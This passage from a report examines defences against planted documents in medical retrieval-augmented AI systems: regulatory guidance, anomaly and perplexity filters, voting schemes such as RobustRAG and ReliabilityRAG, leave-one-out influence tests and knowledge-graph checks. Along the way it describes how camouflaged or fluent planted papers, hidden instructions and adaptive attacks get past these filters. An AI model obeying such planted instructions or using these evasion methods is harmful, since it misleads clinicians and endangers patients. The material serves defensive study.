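Hospitals that buy a finished product usually see its answers and citations but not the evidence pool, so they would need the vendor to supply the log. They have some power to negotiate for this in their contracts. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes a New Jersey health system with 18 hospitals that already writes limits on the use of patient data into its contracts. Hospitals would have to protect the logs carefully, since clinicians' questions often describe patients. Nobody appears to have published a test of this whole routine, so its cost and its chance of catching a planted paper are unknown.

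### Official guidance

US regulators discuss sources mainly when defining which software they will not regulate. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is nonbinding guidance. Software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the software's recommendations must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the maker must also explain the data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, so that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

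These conditions favour a curated collection over the open web. They might not exclude a fraudulent paper, since the *Cureus* article was peer-reviewed literature until its retraction.

Hospitals can also seek certification for their own use of AI. The Joint Commission (2026), which accredits most US health systems, launched a voluntary certification in June that covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It does not certify individual tools. TechTarget reports that it requires quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of AI safety events. Hospitals could use a panel of test questions for that monitoring, but neither the Joint Commission nor the FDA appears to require such a panel, retraction lookups, or logs of retrieved evidence.

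European law may require more. Sulpovar and colleagues say the EU's AI Act requires documentation of the data used in AI decisions. Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence cited the Act when it left the EU and the UK in 2026, although the Act is not UK law.

In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI asked health systems to report errors and malfunctions in clinical AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that ECRI has expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate them. One hospital might dismiss a strange citation as an ordinary mistake, but ECRI could notice that the same paper had led to bad answers at several hospitals. It could do this only if the reports named the documents the model had received, and few hospitals can identify those documents without a log.

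## Checking the evidence pool before and after the answer

A retraction lookup cannot catch a false paper that nobody has exposed, and a system that searches the open web has no fixed collection to vet. Operators can add checks that run when someone asks a question, either on the retrieved passages before the model answers or on the finished answer. Most of these checks look for a passage that is unlike the others or disagrees with them, which is a problem in medicine because sound trials often disagree too.

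### Filters for odd documents

Xian and colleagues, who showed that planted text could rank highly in medical collections, also built a detector for it. The operator starts with documents already known to be genuine on the questions it wants to protect. It calculates the average *μ* of their vectors and a matrix Σ describing how the vectors vary. A new document *d* gets the score

*s*(*d*) = (*f*(*d*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*d*) − *μ*).

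The detector's score is a document's squared distance from the average genuine document, with more weight given to directions in which genuine documents vary little. The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the known genuine ones. It caught nearly all the planted documents in almost every set-up, and over 95% of those made with the method of Zou and colleagues.

Xian and colleagues designed the detector to screen documents as they enter a collection, though an operator could apply the same score to retrieved passages. At the chosen threshold, it flags about 5% of genuine documents, so a batch of 100,000 sound papers would produce about 5,000 false alarms. The planted documents in the main tests contained the question itself, which made them easier to detect because a question's vector points in a very different direction from the vectors of most genuine documents. The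 vector of a fluent false abstract about a migraine drug would probably lie among those of genuine abstracts about migraine drugs, making the abstract much harder to detect.

Fluency also weakens filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ₙ),

where *p*ₙ is the probability the model gave to the *n*th token. In tests by Guo, clean text had a perplexity of 10.3 and formulaic false sentences ranged from 23 to 183, so a simple cut-off separated them. False articles written by a language model had a perplexity of 12.2, which was within the normal range for the collection.

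Jung and colleagues compared several filters against the older kind of planted document, which repeats the question, and their own camouflaged kind, which does not. These are the attack success rates for GPT-5.4-mini on HotpotQA:

| Filter | Documents that repeat the question | Camouflaged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that closely match the question | 9.2% | 75.5% |
| Remove passages with unusual vectors | 62.2% | 75.7% |
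| Have a language model screen each passage | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% |

TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. It first removes retrieved documents whose vectors are suspiciously close together, then those that conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues tested it without an attack, using questions about fictional events that a model could not have learned about in training. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the filter's threshold never brought accuracy above 13%. On HotpotQA, where the model had learned many of the answers in training, TrustRAG discarded only 13% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

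A newly approved drug is more like the fictional events, because the model has learned little or nothing about it. Genuine abstracts from its few trials are also likely to resemble one another, so a filter of this kind could discard the real evidence on the questions where clinicians most need retrieval.

### Answering separately and voting

An alternative is to keep every passage in the pool but limit the influence of each. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, gives the model one passage at a time and collects a separate answer from each. It then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that enough of them share. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), this design mathematically guarantees accurate answers as long as the number of malicious documents stays within a set limit. It also limits prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in one passage can affect only the answer from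 that passage.

The protection depends on how far the genuine evidence agrees. Suppose that ten passages each give a yes or no answer about a treatment, and that the majority leads by *m* votes. If an attacker replaces *r* passages from the majority with false ones on the other side, the lead becomes

*m* − 2*r*.

Contested medical questions are the easiest to manipulate, because replacing a few passages can change which side has the majority. If the passages split six to four, replacing two from the majority with opposing ones reverses the result, whereas the same change to a ten-to-none split leaves it at eight to two. In the earlier example, where five trials found a benefit and five did not, a single replacement creates a false majority.

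An attacker usually cannot choose which genuine passages the planted ones push out of the pool. Even so, if two planted passages displace two of the ten at random, the original six-to-four majority survives only 13% of the time. The vote ties 53% of the time and reverses 33% of the time.

The pool may also contain fewer useful votes than passages. In the older pipeline that Kim and colleagues examined, only about 3.5 of the 16 passages per question were relevant. The rest would provide no basis for a vote, so four planted passages could outvote the genuine evidence. Several passages may also come from one trial, which would then be counted several times. An operator could avoid this by grouping passages by trial before counting.

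Jung and colleagues tested what happens when planted documents outnumber genuine ones. They planted ten camouflaged documents per question, which was often enough to fill more than half the pool. RobustRAG's guarantee does not apply in that case, because it only covers pools where bad passages are a minority. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 56% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

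### Newer methods with formal guarantees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a search for documents that agree. The language model first answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model writes the final answer from that set alone. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

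They tested the method on general questions by placing one document with a hidden instruction among ten. These are GPT-4o-mini's percentages of correct answers on one set of questions:

| Method | No attack | Malicious document ranked first | Malicious document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

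ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. Its advantage over RobustRAG was larger on short biographies, which another model graded out of 100. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80, ordinary retrieval 81 and RobustRAG 61. RobustRAG scored lower because combining answers by keyword loses much of a longer text. This is relevant to summaries of medical evidence, which are closer to biographies than to one-word answers.

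The guarantee applies when an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents. If the contradiction detector is accurate enough, the chance that the chosen set contains a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the pool grows. One of the conditions is that the detector marks a pair of sound documents as contradictory with probability

*ε*₁ < *μ* / *m*, where *μ* < ½

and *m* is the number of sound documents. The theorem is about large pools, but the numbers for a small one show how demanding this is. With eight sound documents, *ε*₁ would have to be below 6%. If those eight are trials that split four to four, 16 of the 28 pairs contradict each other, or 57%. The proof counts every such contradiction as a detector error, although in medicine the detector would be right.

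On contested questions this method could even cause selection skew. Suppose that all ten trials from the earlier example reach the pool. The five favourable trials form one consistent set and the five unfavourable ones another. The sets are the same size, so the system keeps the one with the top-ranked trial and discards the other. The model then writes its answer from only five of the ten trials. An outsider who got one genuine favourable trial to rank first could therefore decide which side the reader sees. Shen and colleagues did not test medical questions, and their reliance on rank suits web search, where reputation affects the order, better than it suits a retriever that measures only similarity.

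*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow step of producing a separate answer for each passage. It forms many small groups of retrieved passages and represents each group as a vector. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors and builds the evidence for the model from the group at the region's centre. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time on one collection of general questions, and accuracy was 71%.

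The guarantee requires that groups without any planted passage outnumber the rest. For *K* passages in groups of *n*, with *ε* planted, the condition is

C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ten passages make 120 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 84 clean groups, which is a majority, but two leave only 56. With groups of two, the condition holds for two planted passages and fails for three.

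Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the resulting vector, but not on how much they can change the answer. Two abstracts about the same drug can have very similar vectors even if one reports a benefit and the other does not, so a small movement within the limit might change a clinical conclusion. Tan and colleagues designed the method to defend against false text and do not claim that it stops prompt injection.

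### Removing one source at a time

Guo's defence acts after the model has answered. It runs the model again without each source in turn and measures how much the answer changes. The influence of source *i* is

Δᵢ = KL( *p*(answer | all sources) ‖ *p*(answer | all sources except *i*) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the source that the model cites had much less influence than another source, the system flags the answer, removes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

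The target is a planted document that leads a model to a false answer while the model credits a trustworthy source. Guo tested the defence with three sources per question, one of them planted, on 100 questions for each kind of attack:

| Planted text | False answers credited to the trusted source | Of these, caught | Left after the defence | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 6 | 2 | 4 | 11% |
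| An explicit instruction | 13 | 10 | 3 | 6% |
| A fluent article with a false citation | 13 | 6 | 7 | 15% |

The model gave the correct answer again in roughly 40% of the flagged cases, and accuracy without an attack did not fall. The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but fluent text again appears harder to detect than an explicit instruction.

The defence covers only a small part of the problem. The fluent article produced a false answer to 68 of the 100 questions, and in most of these the model did not credit the intended trusted source. If a planted paper misleads a model and the model openly cites it, the cited source is also the most influential one, so the test does not flag the answer. The method also worked poorly on models that cite sources more readily. Their ordinary citations often pointed to a source other than the most influential one, so the test either caught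 nothing or raised false alarms on 28% to 45% of answers. When Guo adapted the attack to the defence by also making the trusted source more influential, the number of false answers left after the defence rose from 7 to 12.

Removing one passage at a time can miss several planted documents that agree, because the remaining ones still support the false answer. In the earlier example, the attacker's two replacements produced a false majority of six to four. Removing one of them leaves five to four, so the answer stays the same and neither planted passage looks decisive. An operator could test every pair, but ten passages make 45 pairs, and each needs another run of the model. Removing both planted passages would produce a tie, but so would removing any other two of the six passages on the winning side, so the test could not tell the two planted passages from the four genuine ones. Guo acknowledges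 that removal tests are weak when several sources jointly determine an answer, but tested only one planted source.

A simpler check has another model judge whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. Guo found that this rejected most of the false citations but also 59% of the citations in normal answers, often because the sentence only named a source and made no claim. The check would not help against a planted paper that the model cites correctly, because the paper does support the false claim.

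### Filtering out contradictions

Javadi and colleagues measured how contradictory PubMed abstracts affect models' answers, and they recommend filters that take contradictions into account. A filter could use the study's contradiction scores to compare each abstract with the others retrieved for the question, then drop the abstracts with the highest average scores.

The filter works like a majority vote. If two of ten passages are false and contradict the eight sound ones, each false passage has eight contradictions and each sound passage has two, so the filter removes the false ones. If eight are false, the same calculation removes the two sound ones.

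Such a filter would also discard a lot of genuine research. In the collection that Javadi and colleagues assembled, about 29% of the abstracts had an average contradiction score of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody had planted them.

In the comparison described earlier, models' answers also scored lower with the least contradictory abstracts than with the most similar ones. One likely reason is that abstracts that barely address the question contain little that could contradict anything, so the filter favors them. The comparison included no planted documents, so it doesn't show how much filtering would help during an attack.

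Operators could use contradiction scores to report a disagreement instead of deleting it. An answer that described both groups of trials would give a physician a reason to read them. A false paper would still appear in the answer, but alongside the evidence against it.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

The checks described so far compare sources with one another or with the answer. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues poisoned models' training data and proposed screening a model's output against relationships stored in an external biomedical knowledge graph. This method caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. NYU Langone, where the work was done, says the method runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

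The F1 score is calculated from recall (*R*), here 91.9%, and precision (*P*), the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The two published figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. As with the search for retracted papers, the share of false alarms would rise in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test. If half of the test content was harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless content. With the same error rates and one harmful answer in 100, only about 4% of flagged answers would be harmful.

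Alber and colleagues tested the check on models trained on poisoned data, not on systems that had retrieved false documents. The method could apply to both because it examines only the output. But an answer based on a polished fake trial may contain subtler errors than a poisoned model's output, so the 91.9% figure may not hold for retrieval systems.

The check can fail if its graph is incomplete or corrupted. A graph that lacks a recent discovery cannot confirm it, so a true statement about a new drug may look as suspicious as a false one. If the graph is corrupted, as in the Scorpius experiment, the check could approve the attacker's claim and flag an answer that contradicts it. An operator could reduce this risk by using a graph that experts maintain instead of one that software extracts from every new abstract, but experts would take longer to add new findings.

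### True but one-sided evidence

These methods mostly look for text that is false, unusual or inconsistent with the rest of the pool, so they can miss a one-sided selection of true studies. Suppose promotion has filled the pool with the five favourable trials from the earlier example and pushed out the other five. The abstracts are genuine, so a filter detects nothing unusual. The vote is five to none in the drug's favour. Removing any one trial leaves the answer unchanged, no two trials contradict each other, and a knowledge graph may well contain a link between the drug and the disease.

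A system needs information from outside the pool to find the problem. The most direct source is a reference set of trials. When a question matches a recent systematic review, the system could compare the review's trials with those in the pool. In the example, it would find that the pool contains all five favourable trials and none of the unfavourable ones. It could then add the missing trials or warn the reader.

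Comparing the pool with an existing review would work best for established treatments. A new drug or a rare disease may have no review, and an older review will lack recent trials. A trial that is in the pool but not in the review could be fabricated or just newer, so the system should check it rather than delete it automatically. A review can also miss unpublished trials, though registries that list trials before their results are known can at least show that a trial took place.

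For questions without a review, developers could require the system to run a second search for trials that found no benefit or found harm, and to reserve some places in the pool for them. Changing the wording of the query may not be enough, because a retriever that compares vectors may return much the same abstracts for "benefit" and "no benefit". The system could instead use a classifier to group a larger set of candidates by their results, then choose some from each group.

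Reserving places for opposing evidence has a serious drawback when the evidence is not divided. If ten sound trials all show that a vaccine is safe, the search for opposing studies will favour whatever contradicts them, including a planted paper that would otherwise rank too low to enter the pool. The reader may then think that experts disagree. An operator would need to screen the opposing studies at least as strictly as the others and ensure that the answer shows how much evidence supports each side.

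Weighting studies by quality addresses a different kind of one-sidedness. Suppose six favourable trials of a drug have 50 patients each, and four equally well-conducted unfavourable trials have 1,000 each. A simple vote favours the drug by six to four, although the favourable trials include only 300 patients and the unfavourable ones 4,000. Giving larger trials more weight would prevent someone from winning the vote by promoting many small studies. The version of Shen and colleagues' system for larger pools can already weight documents by any reliability score, so an operator could try using a measure of study quality instead of search rank.

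Weighting would not help in the ten-trial example, where all the trials are alike in size and quality. It also cannot account for trials missing from the pool, and it could increase the influence of a fabricated trial described as large and well designed.

The experiments on the defences above tested attacks that used false answers or hidden instructions, so their success rates don't show how well the defences work against the promotion of true studies. Amirshahi and colleagues found that adding helpful pages made GPT-4.1 more accurate, which is indirect evidence that restoring missing studies would help, but their questions had settled answers. Where the evidence is divided, a test would have to measure whether the answer describes the disagreement fairly, which can't be done by marking answers right or wrong.
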